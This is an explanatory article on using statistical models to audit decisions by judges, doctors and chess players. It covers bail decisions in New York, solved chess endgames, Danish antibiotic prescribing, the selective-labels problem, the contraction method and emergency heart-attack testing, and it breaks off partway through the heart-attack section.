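# When a Learned Model Can Detect Flawed or Biased Decisions by People and by AI Systems

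## What would count as a mistaken or biased decision, and when is it easy to see?

Auditing decisions with a learned model means fitting a statistical or machine-learning model to records of past cases and using it to judge whether the decision-maker decided them well. The decision-maker may be a judge, a doctor, a police officer or another AI system. Psychologists have long asked whether people make systematic mistakes when they predict, a question that Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, traces to Paul Meehl's work of 1954. The question now matters more in practice because predictive models advise or replace decision-makers in criminal justice, health care, hiring and lending, and the usual argument for using them is that people decide badly.

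An audit with a learned model compares the model's prediction for each case with what the decision-maker did, and flags disagreements as possible errors. Some of these will be errors, but in others the decision-maker had information the model lacked or was pursuing a different goal, or the model was wrong.

### The set-up, with a bail judge as the example

Police in the United States arrest over 10 million people a year, and soon after each arrest a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this decision because the law requires judges to base it on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, not on whether the defendant is guilty. In New York State, the judge may consider only the risk that the defendant fails to return to court.

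Four letters describe a case.

- $X$ is the recorded information: facts that both the judge and the auditor can see, such as the current charge and the prior criminal record.
- $Z$ is the private information: whatever the judge picks up in the courtroom that never reaches the auditor's data.
- $D$ is the decision, 1 for release and 0 for detention.
- $Y$ is the outcome, 1 if the defendant fails to appear in court and 0 otherwise.

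The auditor (the learned model, or the analyst using it) has $X$, $D$ and some of the outcomes. For a jailed defendant, the relevant outcome is counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the judge had released them.

A defendant's risk, $r(x,z) = P(Y=1 \text{ on release} \mid X=x, Z=z)$, is the probability of failing to appear after release, given everything the judge could know. The judge forms an estimate of this risk, $\hat r$, and releases the defendant if $\hat r$ is below a decision threshold $t$. Suppose the judge puts the harm of jailing someone at $c_J$ and the harm of a missed court date at $c_F$. Detention then causes harm $c_J$ for certain, while release causes harm $\hat r \, c_F$ on average. Release is better whenever $\hat r < c_J / c_F$, so $t = c_J / c_F$. A judge who thinks a missed court date is two and a half times as bad as a spell in jail should release everyone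 whose risk is below 40%. A more lenient judge has a higher threshold. A defendant whose estimated risk equals the threshold is a marginal case, and the judge could decide either way.

The auditor cannot compute $r(x,z)$ because $Z$ is missing from the data. A model can instead learn $m(x)$, the average risk among people who share the same recorded information. Even a perfect model of $m(x)$ gives the same risk estimate to two defendants with the same recorded information, though the judge may be able to tell them apart.

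One judge may release more people than another because the first judge's defendants were safer. As-good-as-random assignment, in which chance or a rota allocates the cases, removes this explanation because all judges then face similar defendants on average. In New York City, a case goes to whichever judge is working in the courtroom that day. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, within the same borough, courthouse, weekday and year, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to how lenient their judge was.

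### What a disagreement can mean

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the model predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear in court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. These releases look like a large group of bad decisions, but there are four ways to interpret them.

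The judges may have mistaken dangerous bets for safe ones because their prediction $\hat r$ was far below $r$. This is what people usually mean by a mistake, and it is the explanation under which better predictions would help.

They may also have had private information. For example, 100 defendants may have identical records, but fifty have a relative in the courtroom who will make sure they turn up. Those fifty have a 10% risk of missing court, and the other fifty, who have nobody, have a 70% risk. The model has no data on relatives, so it predicts a 40% risk for everyone. A judge who knows about the relatives and uses a 30% threshold correctly releases the first fifty and jails the rest. An auditor who applies the same threshold to the model's prediction would mark all fifty releases as mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes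 the same ambiguity when people can override an algorithm's recommendation, because an override may use information the algorithm lacked or reintroduce errors the algorithm was meant to remove.

The judge may also have different aims. A judge may agree that the risk is 60% and still release the defendant, having set a very high threshold because people lose their jobs when they are jailed. Or the judge may be pursuing a goal other than appearance in court. Kleinberg and colleagues considered two such goals, racial equity and the prevention of violent crime. Whether such aims are acceptable depends on the judge's duties. They aren't prediction errors, and showing the judge better predictions would not change them.

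Finally, the mistake may be in the model rather than in the decision it is checking. The model may have been trained on too few similar cases, on defendants unlike the ones it now scores, or on badly recorded outcomes. In the New York data, released defendants in the riskiest group failed to appear about six percentage points less often than the model predicted. The predicted and actual rates alone aren't enough to tell whether judges released the safer people within that group or the model overstates high risks.

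According to Rambachan, mistaken decisions are hard to identify because the researcher knows neither the decision-maker's preferences nor everything the decision-maker saw. Either one can cause a gap between the model and the choices, even when the decision-maker has mispredicted nothing.

### What "biased" can mean

"Biased" is at least as hard to define as "mistaken". *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, uses data in which Black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to receive monetary bail (release only on payment). Three different faults could each explain that raw gap, but it could also arise without any fault if the two groups of defendants differ in ways that matter for the decision.

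One fault is to overestimate the risk of a group's members, so that $\hat r$ exceeds $r$ for them and not for others. Another is to estimate everyone's risk correctly but apply a lower threshold to one group, so that its members must pose less risk than others to be released. Economists call this second fault taste-based discrimination when it stems from the decision-maker's own preferences. Both faults can produce the same decision. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 20% and the ordinary threshold is 30%. A judge who wrongly believes the risk is 35% will jail the defendant, and so will a judge who knows it is 20% but applies a threshold of 15% to people of the defendant's race.

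Disparate impact means that people who are equally qualified for a decision receive unequal treatment, whatever the cause or intent. In the bail case the equally qualified are, for instance, all those who would come to court if released. Writing $Y^*$ for the outcome on release, there is disparate impact between groups $a$ and $b$ if

$$P(D=1 \mid Y^*=0, a) \neq P(D=1 \mid Y^*=0, b).$$

A disparity between groups can arise even when the judge has accurate beliefs and applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose the judge jails anyone whose risk of failing to appear is above 30%, and 40 of every 100 people in each group would fail to appear. For group $a$, the court's files show exactly who will appear, so the judge releases those 60. For group $b$, the files are empty, so the judge can only assign every member the average risk of 40%. That is above the threshold, so the judge jails all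 100, including the 60 who would have appeared.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Accurate predictions correct a false belief, but they don't help when a judge knows the risks and applies a harsher threshold. In the example just given, the remedy is better files or a different rule. An auditor can't tell the three cases apart by comparing how often released members of each group fail to appear, because those averages include people far from the threshold (the problem of inframarginality).

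### Chess endgames, where every blunder is visible

Mistakes are easiest to see when the right answer is known for every decision, and chess endgames come about as close to this as any human activity. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studies them because there are vast numbers of recorded decisions, experts still get some of them wrong, and a computer can establish the right answer.

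The researchers used only chess positions with at most six pieces on the board. Programmers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, and have stored the results in lookup tables called tablebases, which show whether best play by both sides leads to a win, a draw or a loss. A blunder is any move that worsens this result for the player who makes it, for example by turning a forced win into a draw. An ordinary chess engine would not be a suitable standard. Engines beat the best human players, but in most positions their numerical evaluations are not guaranteed to be correct, and a move that an engine ranks second may lead to exactly the same result as its first choice. Labelling that move an error would mix the player's mistakes with the engine's.

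The positions came from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Anderson and colleagues dropped positions that were already lost, where no move can make things worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

Since the tablebase already identifies every blunder, the open question was what predicts one. The study compared the skill of the player (measured by the Elo rating, a score based on past results), the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. The main measure of difficulty was very simple. If a position has $n$ legal moves and $b$ of them are blunders, its "blunder potential" is $\beta = b/n$, which is the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better than random, and a one-parameter model describes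 roughly how much better. Suppose that a player is $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

$$\frac{b}{c(n-b)+b} = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

The best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the amateurs and $c \approx 100$ for the top players. These values imply that in a position where half the moves are blunders, the amateurs would blunder about 6% of the time and the top players about 1%.

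Difficulty mattered far more than the player's skill or the time left. On a sample of 600,000 amateur decisions, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, a model using only features of the position correctly predicted whether the player would blunder 75% of the time. Blunder potential alone gave 73%, the players' ratings alone 55%, and the time left alone 53%. Adding either ratings or time to the features of the position did not improve the predictions. Raising blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it, although a player with a 600-point advantage wins almost every game. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

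Skill still affects how often players err. When Anderson and colleagues compared players on the same position, using 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the players' ratings predicted errors with 62% accuracy. But an auditor who ranked players by their raw number of blunders would mostly be measuring how difficult their positions were. The same problem arises with doctors and judges, so as-good-as-random assignment of cases is very valuable where nobody can measure a case's difficulty directly.

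In several common solved positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so throwing away the win had no long-term point. Since the aim was fixed and the right answer was known, these moves were mistakes. Without solved positions, the result would have been hard to believe, because one would normally suspect a hidden purpose, such as a trap for the opponent.

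This may not carry over to other settings, for two reasons. First, blunder potential, which accounted for nearly all of the model's predictive power, comes from the tablebase and requires knowing the right answer for every move the player could have made. Someone auditing court decisions has no equivalent. In an online quiz that showed two positions and asked in which one the player had blundered, 720 participants, who lacked this measure, were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the model. Second, even in chess the definition of error assumes an aim. Of two moves that both preserve a draw, one may set the opponent much harder problems. A practical player would call the other move a poor choice, although the tablebase rates them as equal.

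Outside the solved endgames, the benchmark is debatable. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players move by move with an engine of similar strength. Departing from the engine's choice was not necessarily associated with worse performance, and could even be associated with better performance. Disagreeing with an engine is therefore only evidence of an error, whereas disagreeing with a tablebase about a won position is an error by definition.

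### Antibiotics in Denmark, where the laboratory answers later

Medicine rarely has anything like a tablebase, but testing for urinary tract infections comes close. A patient arrives with symptoms that a bacterial infection might or might not explain. The doctor can send a urine sample to a hospital laboratory, but the highly accurate result takes about three days, so the doctor must first decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic immediately or wait. The result arrives whatever the doctor decides, so the auditor can find out who had a bacterial infection, both among patients who received a prescription and among those who did not.

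In *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, Ribers and Ullrich linked such results to Danish administrative registers for 65,919 first consultations at 583 clinics between 2010 and 2012. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic immediately in 39% of consultations, and 38% of the patients had bacteria in their urine. An auditor who saw only these totals would have noticed no problem, but the individual results show that doctors immediately prescribed antibiotics to 61% of the infected patients and 26% of the uninfected ones.

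To estimate how many of these mismatches anyone could have avoided, the researchers trained a model on 1,557 facts about each patient, including age, past prescriptions, earlier test results, employment and the same facts about family members. They then used it to predict the risk of infection in the 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012. The model predicted infection moderately well. Given one infected and one uninfected patient at random, it would assign the higher risk to the infected one about 72% of the time.

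The doctors' errors are easiest to see at the extremes of predicted risk. Among the 100 treated patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 27 had an infection. Among the 100 untreated patients with the highest predicted risk, 81 did. In the middle, the doctors' choices reflected differences between patients that the model missed. At the same predicted risk, the patients they chose to treat were infected more often than those they chose not to treat, and the difference was largest where the model was least certain. This is probably because doctors hear the symptoms described and can run a quick dipstick test whose result never enters the registers. Doctors immediately treated 65% of infected patients when they used a dipstick, compared with 48% when they did not.

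Ribers and Ullrich also scored this advantage by subtracting the error of the doctor's decision from the error of the model's prediction, $|y-m(x)| - |y-d|$. Because the score compares a yes-or-no choice with a probability, it can make a doctor appear to have private information when they have none. At a true risk of 75%, a doctor who knows only the model's prediction and prescribes has an expected error of 0.25, while the prediction itself has an expected error of 0.375. This artefact disappears at a risk of one half, and the difference in infection rates between treated and untreated patients doesn't depend on the score, so the conclusion probably stands.

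The study also measures how often the auditor would be the one in error. The researchers simulated a rule that ignored the doctors' decisions and prescribed to everyone above a single predicted risk, set so that the number of infected patients treated immediately stayed the same. It reversed 39.7% of the doctors' decisions and raised antibiotic use by 7.1%. A second rule overrode doctors only at low and high predicted risk, leaving the middle 52.8% of consultations to them. It cut antibiotic use by 8.1% and unnecessary prescriptions by 20.3%, again with as many infected patients treated. The model was therefore useful for checking decisions at low and high predicted risk, but poor for checking those in between.

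### Aims and selection in the Danish data

Even when we know all the outcomes, we still don't know what the doctors were aiming for. Antibiotic use breeds resistant bacteria, which harms everyone, while delaying treatment harms the patient. *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023) models this trade-off for 36,972 consultations at 175 clinics. In the model, waiting carries a loss of 1 if the patient is infected and 0 otherwise, and prescribing always carries a loss of $\beta$ (a different quantity from the $\beta$ of the chess study). A doctor should then prescribe whenever the probability of infection exceeds $\beta$, so $\beta$ is the decision threshold. The average estimate of $\beta$ was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between clinics.

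The study then simulated what would happen if doctors had the model's predictions but kept their own thresholds. Unnecessary prescriptions fell by 3.9% and the number of infections treated immediately rose by 8.3%, but total prescribing rose by 3.5%. Cutting it by 8.1% also required raising the thresholds. An auditor who wanted to lower antibiotic use would therefore have counted some decisions as mistakes when they reflected the weight doctors give to their patients' discomfort.

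These numbers deserve less confidence than the infection rates. An earlier version, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2020), put the average threshold at 0.56 and found that giving doctors the predictions would cut prescribing by 25.4%. The researchers then changed the sample and how they modelled what doctors learn from examining a patient, and the estimated effect changed sign. Laboratory tests show who was infected, but estimates of what a doctor believed or wanted still depend heavily on the model.

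Some selection also remains, because laboratory results exist only for patients whose doctors chose to send a sample. In the 2023 study's clinics, the number of patients with a laboratory test at a first consultation was equal to about 35% of the number who had at least one dipstick test. Guidance recommends laboratory testing when quick tests are inconclusive, so the sample may over-represent hard cases, and its error rate may not apply to patients whose doctors felt sure.

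Ribers and Ullrich checked this in several ways. The gains from their combined rule were similar at clinics that test often and clinics that test rarely. Clinics with higher rates of positive tests found much the same mix of bacteria as other clinics, and the remaining differences shrank after adjusting for predicted risk. The model's predictions for patients who got an antibiotic for a urinary infection without a laboratory test resembled its predictions for infected patients in the sample. These results are reassuring, but they don't show what a laboratory would have found in untested patients.

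Bacteria in the urine may not be the right standard, because a doctor may deliberately leave an infection without symptoms untreated. But of 1,820 infected patients whom the combined rule would have treated at once and whose doctors had waited, 71.8% received an antibiotic after the test result came in. Since roughly a quarter of such infections clear up without treatment, this suggests that the doctors mostly agreed with the laboratory's standard once they had the result.

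### When the truth is easy to see

The chess and antibiotic studies work because their settings at least approximately meet three conditions. The outcome is known for every case under audit, whichever way the decision went. The decision does not affect the outcome. The outcome is what the decision-maker was supposed to pursue.

The requirement that the decision leave the outcome alone is the least obvious of these. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain it with an umbrella and a rain dance. Let $\pi(D,Y)$ be the payoff from a decision $D$ when the outcome is $Y$. The effect of changing the decision has two parts:

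$$\frac{d\pi}{dD} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial D} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial D}.$$

Carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather ($\partial Y/\partial D = 0$, where $Y$ is the weather and $D$ is the decision), so a good forecast is enough to judge the choice. A rain dance is worthwhile only if it causes rain, and we can't learn that from a forecast, however accurate. Many real decisions involve both a prediction and a causal question. When the same researchers asked which hip and knee replacements had been futile because the patient died within a year, they left out deaths in the first month, which the operation itself might have caused.

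A prescription cannot change whether bacteria were in a sample taken at the consultation, and a chess move cannot change the value that the rules already give it. A bail judge's decision, however, can change the outcome used to assess it. New York law names the aim as appearance in court, but detention prevents a defendant from missing a court date. The records therefore show what defendants do at liberty only for those whom a judge released, a gap known as selective labels.

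## Why do a decision-maker's own choices hide the evidence about them?

The auditor has no outcome for the cases where the judge may have been too harsh. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for machine learning, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The labels are selective because the decisions of the people being audited determined which outcomes anyone would see.

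*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive, especially where a decision screens people in or out. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes how treatment decisions in neurology determine which patients' recovery anyone can observe. Medical statisticians have long known a closely related problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 1983 work showing that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors give a definitive test only to patients they select. But according to Kleinberg and colleagues, the classic psychological studies that compared experts with statistical rules largely ignored the problem. Some looked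 only at the job applicants whom an employer had hired.

### What the model learns instead

A model needs outcomes to learn from, so an auditor of bail decisions has to train it on released defendants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that such a model answers a different question from the one the auditor asked. The auditor wants $P(Y^*=1 \mid X)$, the chance that a defendant with this file would fail to appear if released. The model learns $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of failure among defendants with this file whom a judge thought safe enough to release. The two are related as follows:

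$$P(Y^*=1\mid x) = P(D=1\mid x)\,P(Y^*=1\mid x,D=1) + P(D=0\mid x)\,P(Y^*=1\mid x,D=0).$$

The records supply every term except the last one, the failure rate that jailed defendants would have had.

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. In court, 100 seem agitated and 100 seem calm, but nobody records this. If released, 60% of the agitated defendants and 20% of the calm ones would miss court. The judge jails anyone whose risk is above 30% and estimates both groups' risks correctly, so the judge jails the agitated defendants and releases the calm ones. The records show outcomes only for the 100 who were released, 20 of whom missed court. A model trained on these records therefore assigns a 20% risk to everyone with this file, although the true average is 40%. Since 20% is below the judge's threshold, an auditor relying on the model reports 100 mistaken detentions, even though all 100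 were correct under that threshold.

More data would not help, because with 200,000 such defendants the model would still estimate 20%, only more precisely. Testing the model on cases left out of its training, the usual safeguard in machine learning, would not help either, because only released defendants have outcomes to test against. In the New York data, predicted and observed failure rates among released defendants matched almost exactly over nearly the whole range of risk. This is good evidence that the model's predictions are accurate for released defendants, but the match could be just as close whatever the jailed defendants would have done if released.

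Rearranging the equation gives the size of the error:

$$P(Y^*=1\mid x) - P(Y^*=1\mid x,D=1) = P(D=0\mid x)\,\big[P(Y^*=1\mid x,D=0) - P(Y^*=1\mid x,D=1)\big].$$

In the example, the error is $0.5 \times (0.6-0.2) = 0.2$. It grows with the share of defendants the judge jails, and with the judge's ability to tell risky people from safe ones when their files look the same. If the judge had tossed a coin for each of the 200, the released half would have been a fair sample and the model would have learned the correct 40%. A simple audit like this is therefore more accurate for judges who guess than for judges who use private information well. The error reverses if a judge mistakes harmless nervousness for danger and jails the safer people, because the model then overstates the risk of everyone who shares their file.

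Without further assumptions, the records for this file are consistent with any overall risk between 10% (if none of the jailed defendants would have failed) and 60% (if all of them would have). That range includes the judge's threshold, so we can't tell from the records whether a typical defendant with this file should be released.

### Why the usual repairs fall short

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If judges release one in five defendants of some type, each released defendant counts five times, to represent the four who were jailed as well. In general, the weight is one divided by the probability of release given what is in the file, $1/P(D=1\mid x)$. In the example, each of the 100 calm defendants counts twice, so the weighted sample has 200 calm defendants and the failure rate is still 20%. Weighting doesn't fix the estimate because it corrects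 only for differences recorded in the file, and these defendants differed in how they behaved in the courtroom.

De-Arteaga and colleagues show that weighting can fail even when the decision-maker has no private information. Weighting requires every type of case to have some chance of producing an observed outcome, a condition called positivity. In New Hampshire, for instance, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release such defendants, the weight would be one divided by zero, and any prediction about them would be extrapolated from people arrested for other things.

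De-Arteaga and colleagues tested what this could do in practice, using 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and the outcome (whether the child is placed outside the home within two years) is known only for those. The researchers made an artificial version of the data in which workers dismissed every report except those that a model of their behaviour gave more than a 90% chance of being investigated. In this version, every report dismissed for falling below that threshold was harmless. A model trained on the investigated reports predicted poorly for the reports that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the fault. In the real data, the model trained on investigated reports assigned fairly low risk to those that workers confidently dismissed,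 so the fault does not always occur.

The other common repair is imputation, which fills in each missing outcome with an estimate from similar cases. Lenders have long done this for rejected applicants and call it "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two variants. In one, the model's predicted risks replace only the missing outcomes. In the other, they also replace the known outcomes, so every applicant has a smoothed estimate of risk. Both variants need an assumption about how the known cases relate to the unknown ones, because under selective labels the data alone do not determine a model's average error.

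If judges have useful private information, imputation makes the model look better than it is. Suppose that, besides the 200 defendants above, the judge released 100 people who share a second file, and 30 of them missed court. A model ranks the second file as riskier (30% against 20%), so following it means jailing those 100 and releasing the 100 agitated defendants instead. With imputed outcomes, this swap appears to prevent 30 failures and cause 20, for a net gain of 10. It actually prevents 30 and causes 60. The 30 prevented failures come from court records, but the 20 were imputed from the calm defendants.

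The uncertainty in this calculation comes entirely from releasing people whom the judge jailed. The effect of jailing someone whom the judge released is known, because jail would have prevented any failure to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore describe the problem as one-sided, and a careful comparison can avoid the uncertain side.

### Contraction: only jail, never release

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, which they call contraction, and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. It uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others, and it works like this:

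1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, of whom 120 missed court.
2. Have the model rank those 900 by predicted risk. Its inputs are the files alone.
3. Remove defendants from the top of the ranking, as if jailing them, until the release rate equals that of a stricter judge. If the stricter judge released 800 of 1,000, the model removes 100 people. Suppose 45 of them had missed court.
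4. Count the failures that remain. There are 75, or 7.5% of the caseload.
5. Compare this with the stricter judge's own record. If 100 of the 800 defendants released by that judge missed court, the rate is 10%.

Both rates use the whole caseload as the denominator, so a jailed defendant counts as a case without a failure. Both also come from 800 releases per 1,000 cases, so the difference cannot be due to one side jailing more people. The calculation uses only outcomes that actually happened.

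The stricter judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge and had 20 fewer failures. Jailing 100 of the 900 people the lenient judge released, chosen at random, would have prevented about 13 failures. Jailing the 100 chosen by the model would have prevented 45. The stricter judge did somewhat better than chance but much worse than the model, despite having seen every defendant in person. If courtroom impressions had justified this judge's choices, the judge should have had fewer failures.

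The comparison needs many cases per judge. With 1,000 cases each, a gap of 25 failures is about twice its standard error, so chance could produce one that large about one time in twenty. The comparison also depends on the most lenient judge's caseload, which may be small. Grouping judges of similar leniency helps by pooling their cases.

The method assumes that the two judges faced similar cases, which is reasonable when cases are assigned as good as randomly. It also assumes that a released defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released them. Money bail can violate this second assumption, because a defendant who has paid a large sum has a reason to come back for it. If the stricter judge sets higher bail, some of the difference in failures may come from the bail and not from who was released. The comparison also counts only one kind of failure, so it cannot show that a judge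 who was trying to prevent something else chose badly.

Contraction cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. In the example, it cannot evaluate releasing 95% of defendants, because nobody has seen how the last 100 would behave if released. For the same reason, it cannot show that the most lenient judge jailed someone needlessly.

Contraction measures how well the lenient judge and the model do together, rather than the model alone, because the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail throughout. Suppose the model, free to jail any 200 of the 1,000, would have jailed only 60 of those 100. It would then have released the other 40, whose outcomes are unknown. The more the model agrees with the lenient judge about whom to jail, the closer contraction comes to testing the model alone.

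### New York: what the recorded outcomes show

The largest application is the New York bail study. In its New York results, "crime" means failure to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues started with 1,460,462 cases and dropped those that never reached a release decision, for example because the police had issued a ticket or the court had resolved the case at the first hearing. This left 758,027 defendants. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

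The researchers used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges also saw the defendant and received a recommendation from a local non-profit organisation, based on six questions such as whether the defendant had a full-time occupation and expected anyone to come to court in support. The study therefore compares the model with judges who already had some statistical help.

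Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, the model ranked the first as riskier about 71% of the time. This figure doesn't show whether the model could improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges sort defendants. A much weaker model would help if they released people at random, but even a much more accurate one would not help if they sorted defendants perfectly.

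Released defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest provide better evidence. The 56.3% failure rate among those in the riskiest 1% involves no imputation, because the court recorded what they did. Recorded outcomes can also show which of two models is better at identifying questionable decisions. When the researchers also flagged the riskiest 1% with a logistic regression (a simpler statistical model), the two methods agreed on only 30.6% of the flagged cases. Among released defendants, those flagged only by the tree-based model failed to appear 54.4% of the time, compared with 40% of those flagged only by the regression.

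A very high decision threshold could still explain these releases. To examine this, Kleinberg and colleagues divided judges into fifths by leniency, comparing only judges who sat in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants. The other fifths had release rates 6.6, 9.6, 13.5 and 22.3 percentage points lower.

If judges ranked defendants as the model does and differed only in their thresholds, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the defendants whom a more lenient judge releases. The second-most-lenient fifth of judges could have made all the detentions it added, compared with the most lenient fifth, from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% of those added detentions came from that group. The rest were spread across the whole range of predicted risk and included people the model rated quite safe. The other fifths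 showed a similar pattern.

This comparison needs no imputed outcomes, but private information could explain it. Perhaps the people with safe-looking files behaved alarmingly in court. Contraction can test that explanation against actual failures to appear:

| | Extra defendants jailed, compared with the most lenient fifth | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Second-most-lenient fifth, actual decisions | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
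| Same number jailed, in order of predicted risk | 6.6 points | 20.1% |
| Same reduction, in order of predicted risk | 2.8 points | 9.9% |
| Average of the four stricter fifths, actual decisions | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Same number jailed, in order of predicted risk | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Same reduction, in order of predicted risk | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

On average, the stricter judges jailed about twice as many additional people as they needed to for the reduction they achieved. They chose whom to jail better than chance would have, but whatever they saw in court did not make up for releasing people whose files showed higher risk.

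The most lenient judges may have been unusually good at reading defendants. If so, they had already jailed some dangerous defendants whose risk the model could not detect, and the model would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues raised this objection and reported evidence against it. Their results also don't show whether the stricter judges were pursuing some other aim. That question needs different tests, such as Rambachan's or a comparison of judges with a model of their own habits.

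### New York: what depends on imputation

The study's best-known results come from a different exercise. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and jails from the top, whatever the judge had decided. In the version published in 2018, the rule reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures. (The abstract of the 2017 working paper gave 24.8% and 42.0%.)

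Such a rule releases many people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to impute what those people would have done if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. They took these outcomes from data that had not been used to train the model. This keeps overfitting from inflating the model's measured performance, but it does not remove selection, because those data also include outcomes only for people whom judges released.

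To cancel the rule's gain, the jailed defendants it releases would have to miss court at a rate at least ten percentage points above the imputed one. Of every 100 defendants, judges released about 74 and jailed about 26, and about 11 missed court. A 24.7% reduction means about 2.8 fewer failures, which is just over ten points if the rule released all 26 jailed defendants and more if it released fewer. In the example of the agitated defendants, the gap was 40 points, so an error of this size is conceivable. But it would require New York's judges to be very good at spotting danger that isn't recorded in the files, which is hard to reconcile with the contraction results. Kleinberg and colleagues also found qualitatively similar gains under what they call fairly extreme assumptions about private information.

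The working paper also repeats the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Here "crime" includes both failure to appear and re-arrest, because most of those states ask judges to consider public safety too. The paper reports 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people jailed at the same crime rate. These figures also depend on imputed outcomes.

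The 41.9% reduction in jailing is the harder of the two New York results to check. It would raise the release rate from 73.6% to about 85%, slightly above the 82.9% rate of the most lenient fifth of judges. Contraction cannot test a release rate that high, because no group of judges in the comparison released that large a share of people.

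## What can stand in for the outcomes nobody saw?

Contraction uses only recorded outcomes, so it cannot be used to study the people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. Studying them requires a substitute for the missing outcomes. Medicine offers the best-developed example, because a patient whom a doctor wrongly leaves untested often gets worse soon afterwards, and this is recorded in medical and death records.

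### Heart attacks: letting later health decide

A patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and nausea may have a blocked coronary artery or only acid reflux. No test done in the department can diagnose a blockage. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and looks for a blockage by X-ray. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries some risk of stroke and kidney failure. Doctors sometimes start with a cheaper stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise. A cardiologist who finds a blockage can open the artery with a metal tube called a stent. Doctors learn for certain whether patients have a blockage only if they test them, so the labels are selective here too.

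Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined 246,265 visits to a large, highly ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015, leaving out patients aged 80 or over and those already too ill to benefit. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of these visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% then received a stent or bypass surgery, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer count as a positive result.

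Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, and had it predict which tests would be positive. They reported most results for the quarter of patients left out of training. Doctors' tests had produced 266 positive results in that group. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would have produced another 2,738. The researchers considered this implausible and looked for the reason.

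One likely reason was the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors see it, but research datasets usually lack it, which makes it private information in most audits. This hospital had ECGs for a subset of patients. When the researchers added them to the model, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients in that subset, and for all of the highest-risk untested ones. The original model had learned from tested patients, whose ECGs tended to look worse than those of untested patients with similar records, so it overstated risk for the patients whom doctors had sensibly chosen not to test. Doctors also see many things besides the ECG.

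For this reason, the study uses the model's predictions only to identify groups of patients whom doctors may have handled badly. It then uses those patients' actual outcomes to determine whether the doctors erred, with one criterion for tested patients and another for untested patients.

For tested patients, let $c_T$ be the cost of a test, $c_S$ the cost of a stent, and $\tau$ the average benefit of treating someone who tests positive, all in money. If a share $y$ of a group's tests are positive, testing is worthwhile when $y(\tau - c_S) > c_T$. Doctors have over-tested a group if its yield is below average and

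$$y < \frac{c_T}{\tau - c_S}.$$

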